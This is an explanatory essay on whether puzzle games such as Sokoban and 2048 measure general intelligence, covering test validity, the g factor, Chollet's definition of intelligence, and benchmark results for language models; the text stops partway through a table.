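# Whether puzzle games such as Sokoban and 2048 measure general intelligence or human-specific skills

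## Sokoban, 2048 and what a test of general intelligence has to do

Sokoban and 2048 are single-player puzzle games. In Sokoban, created by Hiroyuki Imabayashi in 1981, the player moves a warehouse keeper who pushes boxes onto marked squares. In 2048, released by Gabriele Cirulli in March 2014, the player slides numbered tiles around a small board and merges equal tiles into larger ones. The rules of both games take a minute to learn, but playing well takes much longer. Computer scientists use both games to compare planning programs and learning methods. More recently, they have also used the games to test language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and can play move by move. Psychologists give comparable puzzles to people and animals.

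This practice often rests on the assumption that a player who does well at such a game has an ability that extends beyond it. General intelligence is a capacity that helps with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether a score in Sokoban or 2048 is evidence of that capacity or of something narrower, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the rules.

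### The rules of Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, and some floor squares are storage locations. There are as many boxes as storage locations, and any box may go on any of them. The player controls a keeper, who walks one square at a time, up, down, left or right. He pushes a box one square ahead by walking into it, if the square beyond it is free. He cannot pull a box or push two at once. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a storage location.

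Here is a very small level, written in the kind of text symbols that *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) gave to language models. The hash signs are walls, @ is the keeper, $ is the box and the full stop is the storage location.

```
######
# .$ #
#  @ #
######
```

The box has to go one square to the left. To push it left the keeper must stand on its right, so the solution is right, up, left. If he goes left, up, right instead, he walks across the storage location, which the rules allow, and pushes the box into the top right corner. To push it back he would have to stand on its right, and to push it down he would have to stand above it, but both of those squares are wall. The keeper can still move, but no sequence of moves will now solve the level. Only the push was irreversible, since he could have turned back after either of his first two steps.

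Joseph Culberson, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, calls such an arrangement an "unrecoverable configuration". Two boxes side by side against a wall are another example, because the keeper cannot get between them or push both at once. Much of the skill in Sokoban is seeing these traps several pushes ahead.

### The rules of 2048

The board in 2048 has four rows of four cells and starts with two tiles on it. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2022) gives the rules. The player chooses one of four directions, and every tile slides that way until it meets the edge or another tile. Two equal tiles that meet merge into one tile of double the value, and the player scores the new tile's value. A merged tile cannot merge again in the same move (*On the Complexity of Slide-and-Merge Games*, 2015). The game then adds a tile in a random empty cell, a 2 with probability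 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. The game ends when no move is possible. The player wins by making a 2048 tile but may keep playing.

Take the board on the left below and slide it to the left, with dots for empty cells.

```
2  2  4  .         4  4  .  .
.  8  .  8    ->  16  .  .  .
.  .  .  .         .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .         .  .  .  .
```

In the top row, the two 2s merge into a 4, and the old 4 slides over next to it. These two 4s can't merge until the next move. In the second row, the two 8s merge into a 16. The player scores 4 + 16 = 20 points. Thirteen cells are now empty, and the new tile may be a 2 or a 4 in any of them, so this move can lead to 26 different boards.

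In Sokoban, the same moves always lead to the same position, so a solution that worked once will work again, but a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2048, a poor slide typically leaves a small tile stuck among large ones, taking up space that later merges can free. The harm comes when these errors accumulate until the board is full.

A player who fails to reach the 2048 tile can't put much of the blame on bad luck. In *Computational bounds for the 2048 game*, Slizkov (2023) proved that some strategy reaches it with probability at least 0.99969, so the best possible play fails at most about three times in ten thousand games. He also proved that a player can always reach the 256 tile, whatever new tiles appear. An unlucky enough run of tiles could probably keep even a perfect player from 2048, but such runs are very rare. On a board with one row fewer, the proved probability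 drops to about 0.958, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra cells protect against bad luck. The comparison is only rough because both figures are lower bounds. In *Playing 2048 With Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a program that chose its moves at random rarely got beyond the 128 tile.

As tests, 2048 and Sokoban have opposite faults. A single game of 2048 is a noisy measurement, since the same player may stop at 512 today and reach 2048 tomorrow, so only an average over many games is informative. A Sokoban level gives a clear but coarse result, because it is either solved or unsolved. A player who has an excellent plan but makes one careless push gets the same mark as a player with no plan.

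### What it means that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete

Papers that use Sokoban as a test often mention that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given any amount of time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. A fast method for solving every Sokoban level would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and few computer scientists expect anyone to find one.

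Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proves the result by showing how to build a level that imitates a computer with a limited memory tape. The level combines small devices made of walls and boxes. One is a passage that the keeper can cross from left to right as often as he likes but cannot cross the other way without stranding a box. Other devices store a symbol of the tape in the positions of their boxes. Culberson connected the devices so that the keeper carries out the steps of the computation by walking through the level, and wrong turns leave boxes that can never be put away. The last box is in a corridor that the keeper can reach only if the computation ends in "yes", so the level has a solution exactly when the computation gives that answer.

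The theorem describes how the work grows as levels get larger without limit. A level of fixed size has a finite number of positions, and a large enough table could list a good move for each of them. Culberson's levels also do not look much like the ones people play. In his, no box is ever more than a push or two from its storage location, whereas in popular levels the player has to push scattered boxes some distance to a block of adjoining storage squares. He left open how hard the game is when the storage squares must adjoin.

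Some Sokoban levels are also easy at any size. Monti and colleagues cite the theorem when they introduce the game as a test of planning, but the levels they used are corridors one square wide with a single box, solved by walking in one direction. The theorem is not evidence that a particular level is hard for a person or a machine. The corresponding proofs for 2048 don't show that the standard game is hard either, because they concern boards of any size and sometimes leave out the random tiles.

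### Two senses of general intelligence

Researchers have defined general intelligence precisely in two quite different ways. The older definition comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many sets of mental tests and call it the positive manifold. The g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on the different tests.

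An example with invented numbers shows what kind of thing this is.

| Player | Sokoban levels solved | Average 2048 score | Words defined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3,000 | 20 |
| Ben | 7 | 6,000 | 31 |
| Cleo | 9 | 11,000 | 44 |

Whoever is ahead in one column is ahead in all three. A real study would need many more people and more tests, but a g factor comes from this pattern. With only Cleo's scores, we would have three numbers in three different units and nothing to correlate. She can be high or low on g compared with other people, but her scores alone contain no g factor. The same is true of one crow or one program. A thousand copies of a program that always played the same way would get identical scores, apart from the luck of the tiles in 2048. Without differences between the copies there would be no factor to find, even if the program solved every puzzle it was given.

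Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, made this point against the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who had described g as a mental mechanism that evolved to deal with new problems. They compared g with birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help explain differences in health, athletic ability and survival, but birth weight is not a mechanism inside a person. They also quoted Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, who held that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in a single person but could never have discovered g that way.

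The positive manifold depends on the population as well as on the tests. In one of Spearman's analyses, the average correlation between tests was 0.47 among people of normal ability and 0.78 among people of low ability. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) calculated the same average for 23 programs from a 2015 general video-game playing competition, across 49 games that included Sokoban. It was 0.106, so a program's success at one game did little to predict its success at another.

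The other sense of general intelligence is success over a wide task distribution, meaning a varied set of tasks, each with a weight. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) cites an old phrase for it, "the capacity of getting along well in all sorts of situations". Because a tester can look for this in a single player, it is the more natural notion for an animal or an AI system. But if every conceivable problem has equal weight, no method does better than any other on average, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Somebody has to decide that some tasks matter more, and the ranking of players may depend on that decision.

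Even when the tasks are fixed, it is hard to judge breadth from a table of scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to call a player general if it solves all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. In their example, two players, A and B, each solve 15 of 24 problems spread over six tasks. A looks more general when the problems are grouped by task, because it solves at least one in every task while B fails two tasks completely. But B has the better claim under their definition, because it reliably solves the easy problems and its success rate falls sharply as they get harder. A's failures are scattered over all levels of difficulty and include every problem in one subject area.

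A score from one game cannot establish general intelligence in either sense. Estimating the g factor requires results from other tests and other players, and showing breadth requires results from other tasks. A Sokoban score is at most an indicator of general intelligence, and only evidence from outside the game can show how good an indicator it is.

### What can come between a score and an ability

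A test is valid to the extent that its score reflects what it is meant to measure and not something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 53% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of validity. Monti and colleagues used Sokoban corridors to measure planning, but they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the shortest solution move for move. Some apparent planning failures may therefore be counting errors, because, as they point out, a small chance of miscounting at each step compounds over a long corridor. With a 1% chance of a slip per square, a model that plans correctly would still give a correct answer for a 100-square corridor only about 37% of the time.

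A prior is knowledge or an expectation that a player brings to a task before seeing it. Most adults who open 2048 for the first time can already read numerals and know that twice 64 is 128. A language model's training text may have included whole strategy guides. Both start with priors, but not the same ones. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. This is easy enough for numerals but much harder for diffuse knowledge, such as a sense of how solid objects block one another.

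Such differences become serious when a tester compares two groups. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same quality in the same way in both. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* applies this principle to a children's intelligence test: scores should differ only where people differ in the quality measured. Statisticians check this in stages, which *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* lists for a questionnaire used with veterans and other patients. They ask whether the same questions go together in both groups, then whether each question is equally closely tied to the underlying quality, and then whether people with the same amount of that quality give the same answers on average.

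Sokoban may well fail this condition. In the small level above, a person sees the keeper directly below the box. A language model receives the level as a line of text, with one character marking the end of each row, so the keeper comes seven characters after the box. A level that tests foresight in a person may also test the model's ability to keep track of columns, in which case equal scores would not mean equal foresight.

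The kind of program that produced a score also matters. A solver is a program written or trained for only one game. Guei trained a 2048 solver that reaches the 32768 tile in 72% of its games but cannot play Sokoban.

A language model needs a harness to play these games. The harness is the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. In the 2048 harness of *GameWorld* (2026), the model receives a short text of the rules and chooses one action at a time. Some models press arrow keys, and others pick named commands such as "move_up". A harness can also help solve the puzzle. In one set-up, Monti and colleagues gave their models only instructions, a key to the symbols and one worked example. In another, the model described the level in a formal planning language, and a conventional planning program searched for the solution. Success in the second set-up depends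 partly on the planning program, so a model's score means little unless we know which harness it used.

### Four answers

Researchers and critics have given, or could give, four answers to the question of what a score on such a game measures:

1. The games measure a general capacity, so that a player of any kind who does well at them has an ability that helps with many other unfamiliar problems.
2. The games measure human-like intelligence, the ability to learn the sorts of things people learn from the sorts of priors people have, and that is the right thing to measure.
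3. The games reward human-specific skills, which people owe to their own evolution, senses or culture and which an equally capable mind of another kind might lack.
4. Each game measures only skill at that game.

The claim that puzzle games measure human-specific skills has a weak and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. The weak form is that scores depend partly on such skills. For example, a mind that reasons as well as a person but cannot read a flat picture as a room seen from above would do badly at Sokoban on a screen, and its low score would be a misleading measure of its reasoning. The strong form is that scores depend only on such skills, so better reasoners would have no advantage among players who read the picture equally well. Evidence that people find the game easier than some other kind of mind does supports the weak form, but the strong form needs evidence that general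 ability makes no difference among players with equal human-specific skills.

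## The view that puzzle games measure a general capacity

Researchers who hold that puzzle games measure a general capacity first cite the games' practical merits, then make a claim about what a score must reflect once a tester has removed the obvious distractions.

### Why researchers choose puzzle games

2048 has short rules and only four moves, but it has about 4.4 × 10^16 positions according to *ProxyWar* (2026), which compares game-playing programs that language models wrote.

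Puzzle games also require little knowledge, unlike quiz games, and no quick reflexes, unlike shooting games. In Sokoban, the player can think for as long as they like before each move. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, included 2048 among twelve video games for testing language models, on the grounds that puzzle games require logical reasoning and planning over several steps.

Testers can make a Sokoban level harder by adding boxes or narrowing passages, and they can use a program to generate new levels so that no player has seen the answers. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language to describe whole games, so that testers can quickly write new ones when models have learned the old ones too well. A program can also score Sokoban without a judge by checking whether every box is on a storage location, and Park and colleagues score 2048 by how far the player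 gets towards the 2048 tile.

The argument for this view works by elimination. A player facing a new level cannot remember the solution, and neither schooling nor dexterity helps much. Whatever separates good players from bad ones must then be something like the ability to foresee consequences and make plans, which is useful almost everywhere. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) give a version of this reasoning in *lmgame-Bench*. They list perception, reasoning, memory and long-range planning as abilities that video games require, and observe that people expect the same abilities of modern AI models.

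### Sampling games instead of picking one

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the most careful statement of the view. It points out that researchers once expected progress in chess to produce techniques for real-world problems, and that it did not. It proposes testing a player on a large sample of games it has never seen, rather than on Sokoban or any other single game.

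Their starting point was a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments:

```
intelligence of a player = sum over all environments of
                           2^(-K) × expected reward in that environment
```

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 20-bit description counts 1/1024 as much as one with a 10-bit description. The definition cannot be applied directly because no program can calculate K for every environment. It also ignores time, so a player who takes a billion years per move can score as well as one who moves at once.

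Schaul and colleagues replaced "all environments" with the games that a tester can write in a game-description language, a small programming language in which every valid text is a game. They replaced K with the length of the text plus the logarithm of the game's running time. The player has a fixed amount of time for each game and decides when to stop practising. Only the average score after that point counts, so experimenting during practice doesn't lower the player's score. The tester draws games at random, favouring short descriptions, and averages the results, an estimate that improves as more games are added.

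Schaul and colleagues argued that even when simple games get more weight, complex games together still count for a lot because there are many more of them. If every string of bits were a valid game, for instance, there would be 1,024 times as many 20-bit games as 10-bit ones, and the two groups would have equal total weight. The researchers also argued that the test can rank players even if most random games are pointless. Every player fails the impossible games and every competent player solves the trivial ones, so the games in between decide the ranking.

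Defenders of this view partly conceded the objection that a test built from games written in a description language might measure only a narrow kind of reasoning. Whether it does depends on the language. A language for grid puzzles is poorly suited to writing poker or a courtroom drama, so whoever designs the language decides much of the task distribution before anyone samples a game. A high average score would show a capacity that is general across the games the language readily produces, but any wider claim needs further evidence.

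### PuzzleJAX and the success of blind search

Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, applied this approach to puzzles on a grid. Togelius was again one of the researchers. They built on PuzzleScript, a language that the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013 and that hobbyists have used to write thousands of puzzles. In PuzzleScript, one rule covers all the pushing in Sokoban:

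```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
```

When a player moves towards an adjacent crate, the crate moves in the same direction. There is no rule for pushing a second crate along with the first, so two crates in a row do not move.

Earle and colleagues collected more than 26,000 PuzzleScript files, rebuilt the game engine to run roughly ten times faster, and tested several kinds of player on about a dozen games. The simplest player was breadth-first search, which tries every possible move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on. Although it was limited to a million search steps and contained nothing specific to crates or walls, it completely solved half of the games.

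Agents trained by reinforcement learning did less well. They earned rewards for getting closer to the winning condition, which often misled them. In *Atlas Shrank*, where the player has to carry boulders to build stairs, an agent would walk to the spot directly below the exit and stay there.

The language models received each level as text, together with the rules, and had ten attempts of up to 100 moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, won all its attempts at a game of sliding boulders and half its attempts at basic Sokoban. The models won almost no attempts at most of the other games, including one in which the player pushes and pulls letters to spell "cat" or "act".

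These results probably understate what language models could do even then. Earle and colleagues note that the models they tested were old, had no record of their earlier moves, and couldn't undo mistakes. The limit of 100 moves was also tight for some games, since people who solved levels of *Atlas Shrank* took 99 moves on average. We know little about how hard people found the puzzles, because the website recorded only successful solutions.

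Blind search can solve small Sokoban levels because they have few positions. The small level shown earlier has eight floor squares and one box, so it has at most 8 × 7 = 56 positions, and a program can check them all. Even a level with 30 floor squares and four boxes has at most 712,530. A procedure that nobody would call intelligent can therefore solve a puzzle of this size, even if people find it hard. The fact that people or language models find a puzzle difficult does not show that it requires intelligence.

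Different kinds of player also find different puzzles hard. Breadth-first search struggled with *Not Snake*, in which each step changes the colour of a square. A field of 25 squares has 2^25, or about 33.6 million, colour patterns, too many for the search. The trained agents did not solve the game either, but they came closer. If a puzzle's difficulty were just the amount of intelligence it demands, puzzles should rank in much the same order for every kind of player.

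A defender of the general-capacity view can reply that search succeeds by means a person lacks. The program can try moves freely in an exact copy of the game, whereas nobody solves Sokoban by visiting 700,000 positions. Someone who solves the level after a few attempts must have done something cleverer, and that may well be a general ability. This is a good reply, but it means the tester must limit how many positions a player may try as well as counting solved levels. The time limit that Schaul and colleagues proposed would not limit positions in this way, since a fast computer can examine a million of them very quickly.

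Schaul and two colleagues had objected to a similar argument about chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, many commentators concluded that chess did not require intelligence, which the researchers saw as moving the goalposts. Their criticism is fair when people stop calling any task intelligent once a machine has mastered it. But anyone who relies on a test needs to know whether a simple trick can produce a high score, as it can on small grid puzzles.

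A language model may also find the trick for itself. In a 2025 study by Lehrach and colleagues, a model wrote a program that simulated a new board game, and a conventional search used the program to choose moves. This worked better than letting the model choose moves directly, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports the same result for noughts and crosses and Connect Four. It also shows that a simulator can accurately predict the results of random moves and still lead to poor play. A model that solved Sokoban this way would show programming skill, which is arguably more general than skill at pushing boxes but is not what the tester set out to measure.

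### Which games can serve as ability tests

Psychologists who use video games to test people worry that, with enough practice, a player stops thinking about a game and plays it by habit, so the score reflects the practice. The psychologist María Ángeles Quiroga and colleagues therefore set out three conditions a game must meet to keep revealing differences in ability. It should be moderately complex, players should have no skills from earlier games to carry over, and it should have low consistency, meaning that the same responses do not keep working from one session to the next.

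Sokoban can meet the requirement of moderate complexity if the tester picks the levels well. A corridor with one box is too easy to separate people, and an expert level may be too hard for anyone to solve in the time available. The tester has less control in 2048, since the standard board is always the same size. The game still allows a wide range of scores, because almost anyone can make a 64 tile and few beginners reach 2048.

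2048 can be more consistent to play than Sokoban, even though it adds tiles at random and no two games are alike. A player can use one habit in every game: keep the largest tile in a corner and avoid the slide that would move it out. After a week of this, much of the play needs little thought. A Sokoban level is completely consistent once the player has solved it. New levels are much less consistent, although experienced players learn to recognise common traps.

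The requirement that players not benefit from earlier experience is the hardest to meet. Both games are famous, many other video games contain box-pushing puzzles, and a friend can explain in one sentence the 2048 habit of keeping the largest tile in a corner. A tester can ask people what they have played and exclude the experienced ones, but a language model trained on a large part of the internet may have no inexperienced version to test. Together, the criteria favour new Sokoban levels of medium difficulty, given to people who have never played. A single long session of 2048 would be a worse test, at least once players have discovered the corner habit.

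The ban on carry-over is in some tension with the claim that the games measure something general, because a general capacity is supposed to help with many tasks and so ought to carry over from one game to the next. Quiroga and colleagues want to exclude learned tricks, which are in principle different from ability, but a person who has spent years on spatial puzzles may have acquired both, and one score will not separate them.

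### From little knowledge to general ability

The argument by elimination fails because knowledge and dexterity are not the only alternatives to general intelligence as explanations of a high score. A good Sokoban player might have an unusual memory for layouts, more patience than other people, or a talent for imagining objects moving on a grid. None of these requires much knowledge, and none necessarily helps with a legal problem or a broken engine.

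Guei's 2048 solver, which cannot play Sokoban, illustrates the gap. The little knowledge that 2048 demands did nothing to make the program's skill general.

A test that depends heavily on knowledge can also be a good indicator of a general capacity, provided that everyone has had similar chances to learn. A vocabulary test measures almost nothing but knowledge, yet it is one of the better single indicators of the g factor among people who grew up with the same language. The usual explanation is that people who reason well learn more words from the same books and conversations.

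Puzzle games require little knowledge, so they are fair to people with different schooling, and a lack of schooling does not explain a low score. Showing that the games measure a general capacity also requires evidence from other tasks. Researchers have some evidence of this kind for people, whose scores on a range of video games correlate with their scores on ability tests. This evidence supports the view far better than the shortness of the rules does, but it does not automatically apply to AI systems.

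### Unseen games as the real test

In 2026 Togelius and colleagues published a paper arguing that playing a game well matters less than learning a new one quickly. They proposed that an AI system should win the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online game shop, or on Apple's App Store, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. The system should have no prior training on any of the games and should need about as much playing time as a person.

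The argument rests on the weaknesses of each main method, which NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises. Reinforcement learning produces players that can fail when a tester changes the colours on the screen. Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Many of language models' successes depend on a harness that engineers built for the particular game, and their scores fall sharply without it.

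The Popular Science article reports that one trained system may need four million key presses of practice to finish a game. At the rate the system plays, that takes about 37 hours, while a typical person needs under 10. The system therefore takes about four times as long to learn, which is a smaller gap than four million key presses makes it sound.

Google DeepMind (2026) points out that its early DQN system learned 49 Atari games without being engineered for any one of them, which also qualifies the criticism that game-playing systems are experts at a single game. The learning method was general in that sense, although each trained copy could play only the game it had practised. Anyone designing a test of unseen games therefore has to specify whether it measures the method or the trained player.

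Other parts of the paper quickly became dated. Togelius and colleagues treated programming as a special case because it resembles a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and they thought AI's abilities outside such well-structured areas were still limited. By November, in *Advice for young researchers* (2026), Togelius was describing AI agents as "in some senses, superhuman" at mathematics as well as programming. He added that an agent can turn a research idea into a finished paper, usually a solid but boring one. Mathematics might count as another well-structured game, but a whole research project is hard to describe that way. The point about harnesses is also weaker now, because in *AutoHarness* (2026) language models write their own code to check whether a move is legal.

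The claim that language models almost always fail at unseen games fitted the evidence from early 2026. In *AI GameStore*, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that seven models scored below a tenth of the human average on most of the paper's games. In the spring, models scored under 1% on new puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores are weak evidence about what AI could do at the end of the year.

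Progress in other areas has done more to weaken the conclusion that Togelius and colleagues drew from such failures. They reasoned that an AI system that cannot handle a new video game, which is a controlled and simplified world, is unlikely to cope with the real one. If a model can carry out unfamiliar research but fails at an unfamiliar puzzle, its puzzle score is a poor guide to its other abilities. Researchers would need both results from the same model to settle the matter. Success would be easier to interpret than failure, because a system that learned 100 unseen commercial games as quickly as people do would have shown considerable breadth.

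### Whether two games are enough

Critics can fairly object that two games are too few to measure anything general. The best reply is that Sokoban and 2048 are quite different items from a much larger test, and even a small sample provides some information. Spearman thought every mental task reflects general intelligence to some degree. If he was right, the choice of items matters less than their number.

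How many items a test needs depends on how closely success at one goes with success at another. Suppose that every pair of games has the same correlation, r. Then total scores on two separate sets of k games have a correlation of

```
k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)
```

Spearman's average correlation between tests was 0.47 for people of normal ability. At that level, the total score on two tests would correlate at 0.64 with the total on another two, and totals from sets of six tests would correlate at 0.84. The average correlation between games was 0.106 for the competition programs that Hernández-Orallo analysed. At that level, totals from pairs of games would correlate at only 0.19, and it would take all 49 games to reach 0.85.

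Two games can be a rough but usable test of general capacity in people, if scores on puzzle games correlate about as strongly as scores on Spearman's tests did. For programs like those in the competition, two games are nearly worthless as a test. Language models may be more like people in this respect, but researchers have to measure the correlations between the models' scores on different games to find out.

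The calculation also depends on the games being a fair sample of the tasks that matter. Researchers picked Sokoban and 2048 because they were famous and easy to program, and developers who want a good score know to train for them. Schaul and colleagues would draw the games at random from a very large supply, which would in effect keep the choice secret until the test begins. PuzzleScript already has thousands of games.

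## The view that they measure human-like intelligence, and that this is the right thing to measure

Hobbyists wrote PuzzleScript's games for other people to play, so even a random sample of the games is biased towards human tastes and abilities. Some researchers see nothing wrong with that. They argue that every intelligence test favours some set of problems, that human problems are the ones worth favouring, and that testers should make this choice openly.

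### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) made the best-known case for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He complained that developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed game. They can write their own knowledge of the game into the program, so that the intelligence on display is largely theirs, or let it practice without limit until little in the game is new to it. Guei's 2048 solver has this kind of skill.

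Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks. Put into words, the core of his formula is:

```
intelligence over a scope = average over its tasks of

    value of the task × generalisation difficulty
    ---------------------------------------------
                 priors + experience
```

The full version also averages over the different courses of practice a player might get and accounts for the skill level the player has to reach.

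Chollet defines the other terms relative to the solution, which is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of the solution's information that the player has at the start. Experience is the new information about the solution that practice supplies to the player, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that even a perfect grasp of the practice situations would leave out. This difficulty is close to 0 if the test repeats the practice.

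Suppose that Dora and Emil each solve eight of the same ten new Sokoban levels. Neither had played before, but Dora practised on 5 levels and Emil on 500. With invented values, and the value of the task set to 1, the sums look like this:

| Player | Practice levels | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.0 |
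| Emil | 500 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |

Their scores are equal, but Dora's result is four times Emil's. Even Emil's 0.5 is too high if, as is likely, his 500 levels contained many of the traps in the test. If his generalisation difficulty were 0.1, his result would fall to 0.1, a twentieth of Dora's. Dora's lead also depends on the estimate of her priors. If she had spent her childhood on other box-pushing games, so that her priors were really 0.7, her result would drop to about 0.67, not far above Emil's original 0.5.

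Nobody can calculate the real values in Chollet's formula, as with Legg and Hutter's definition, so it is more useful as advice on how to design a test. A tester who cannot measure priors and practice can at least try to hold them equal, which is the purpose of most of Chollet's recommendations. He recommends that the tasks be new to the developers as well as to the system, that the tester list every prior the test assumes, and that the system get only about as much practice as a person would need. An ordinary game can become such a test if the tester holds back variants that nobody has trained on.

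One can accept all this as advice and still reject the definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. The doubt seems reasonable, since an elderly engineer may pick up new games slowly and still understand a broken machine better than any quick learner. Most people would call that intelligence, but under Chollet's formula it would mostly count as experience.

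### Core knowledge as a basis for comparing minds

Efficient learning could in principle be tested on any tasks. Chollet wanted to use human tasks because he thought human ability was much narrower than it feels to us. Shown a scatter of points, people quickly draw a nearly shortest route through all of them, but they are poor at finding the longest route. They can solve mazes and packing puzzles in two dimensions, do worse in three, and cannot cope with four. Nearly everybody would fail a four-dimensional Sokoban, so a tester would learn very little about how people differ.

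Chollet concluded from this that a human frame of reference is "necessary". He thought human-relevant problems were the only broad scope that testers understood well enough to use. This doesn't quite show that the scope must be human, since a zoologist could choose problems that matter to crows. The stronger reason for choosing human problems is that people mostly want to know whether AI systems can do what people do.

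Holding priors equal requires a list of them, and Chollet took his from research on core knowledge, the few notions that some psychologists think infants have from birth or soon after. His list covers solid objects that persist and collide, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry such as symmetry and being inside something. He then wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles meant to require no other prior knowledge. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs these tests, also presents core knowledge as the basis for a fair comparison between people and machines.

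Sokoban fits the list fairly well. It has solid boxes, walls and a keeper with a goal, and a player who knows how such things behave has only a few rules left to learn. 2048 fits less well because it uses numerals, which people learn through schooling, though a tester could replace them with pictures in a fixed order. Its tiles can also merge, which solid objects do not do.

It is harder to say whether all the players have the knowledge on the list. Nobody built core knowledge into language models, and they may have picked up some of these notions from text and pictures but not others. If a model hasn't firmly learned that boxes block one another, it has to learn this during the test, and its score will reflect both the missing prior and how slowly it learns. Chollet answers that developers can read the list and supply what is missing. He also admitted that his list might be wrong or incomplete,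 and that he had not established ARC's validity.

Human players are also a problem, because they usually bring far more than core knowledge to the test. An adult attempting a grid puzzle has spent decades handling objects and reading diagrams, and has very likely played video games. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, an interviewee from the ARC Prize said that people don't really have training data for such puzzles, apart from "a few evolutionary priors", but this is hard to believe of adults.

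### The Multiverse of Human Games

Chollet tried to reduce a test to a few shared priors. In AI GameStore, published in February 2026, Ying and colleagues instead let people use everything they know and looked for breadth in the games.

On this view, a game is human if people designed it for people to play. The "Multiverse of Human Games" is the set of all such games, including those not yet invented, together with the likelihood that people would create and spread each one. The likelihoods matter because a distribution over all computable tasks would give most of its weight to games that nobody would want to play. On this account, a machine approaches human-like general intelligence if it learns a representative sample of the Multiverse as well as a typical person does with the same amount of play.

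Nobody can sample games that don't exist yet, so the researchers took the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries. This gave 7,500 entries, though the same game can appear in several countries. They also collected 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to pick out the games that suited the test, which left 100. People had to be able to play each game within a few minutes and without much special knowledge, which ruled out poker. A program had to be able to score the game, and it had to be simple enough to rewrite in JavaScript.

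Another language model wrote a new version of each game. The researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game. Rewriting the games avoided copyright problems and meant that a model could not have memorised the exact levels. To check that the copies were faithful, 25 people compared some of them with clips of the originals. They rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100 on average, against 17 for clips of unrelated games.

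The researchers then recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten games once, for 120 seconds per game. Seven models played all 100 games three times, using a harness that paused the game after every second. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose keys for the next second. People and models had the same two minutes of game time, but models had no time limit between moves, and many took at least 20 minutes to finish a game.

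### What the models scored

The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, though an appendix lists the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 8.26%. The top six models' scores were too close to separate statistically.

The 8.5% is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down a long way. Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100 and counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that matched the median person in 60 games and scored zero in the other 40 would get about 16, although its ordinary average would be about 60. The real models did much worse than that. They scored under 1% of the human median in 30 to 40% of the games and typically 10 to 30% of it in the rest, though in a handful of easy games a model beat the median person.

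The human scores in the comparison are less precise than their decimal places imply. The 106 people played ten games each, so each median comes from only about eleven players. Other tests use even fewer. The human figures in *GameWorld* come from two players, a novice and an expert, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%, so whether a model that completed 60% was above "human level" would depend on which player it was compared with.

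To find out where the models were weak, three of the AI GameStore researchers rated every game from 0 to 5 on seven abilities. Compared with people, the models did worst on games that demanded memory, planning or working out rules that the description left unstated. Many of the games put their main demand on a single ability, and the average scores on those were as follows:

| Main demand of the game | Number of games | Model score, % of human median |
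|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
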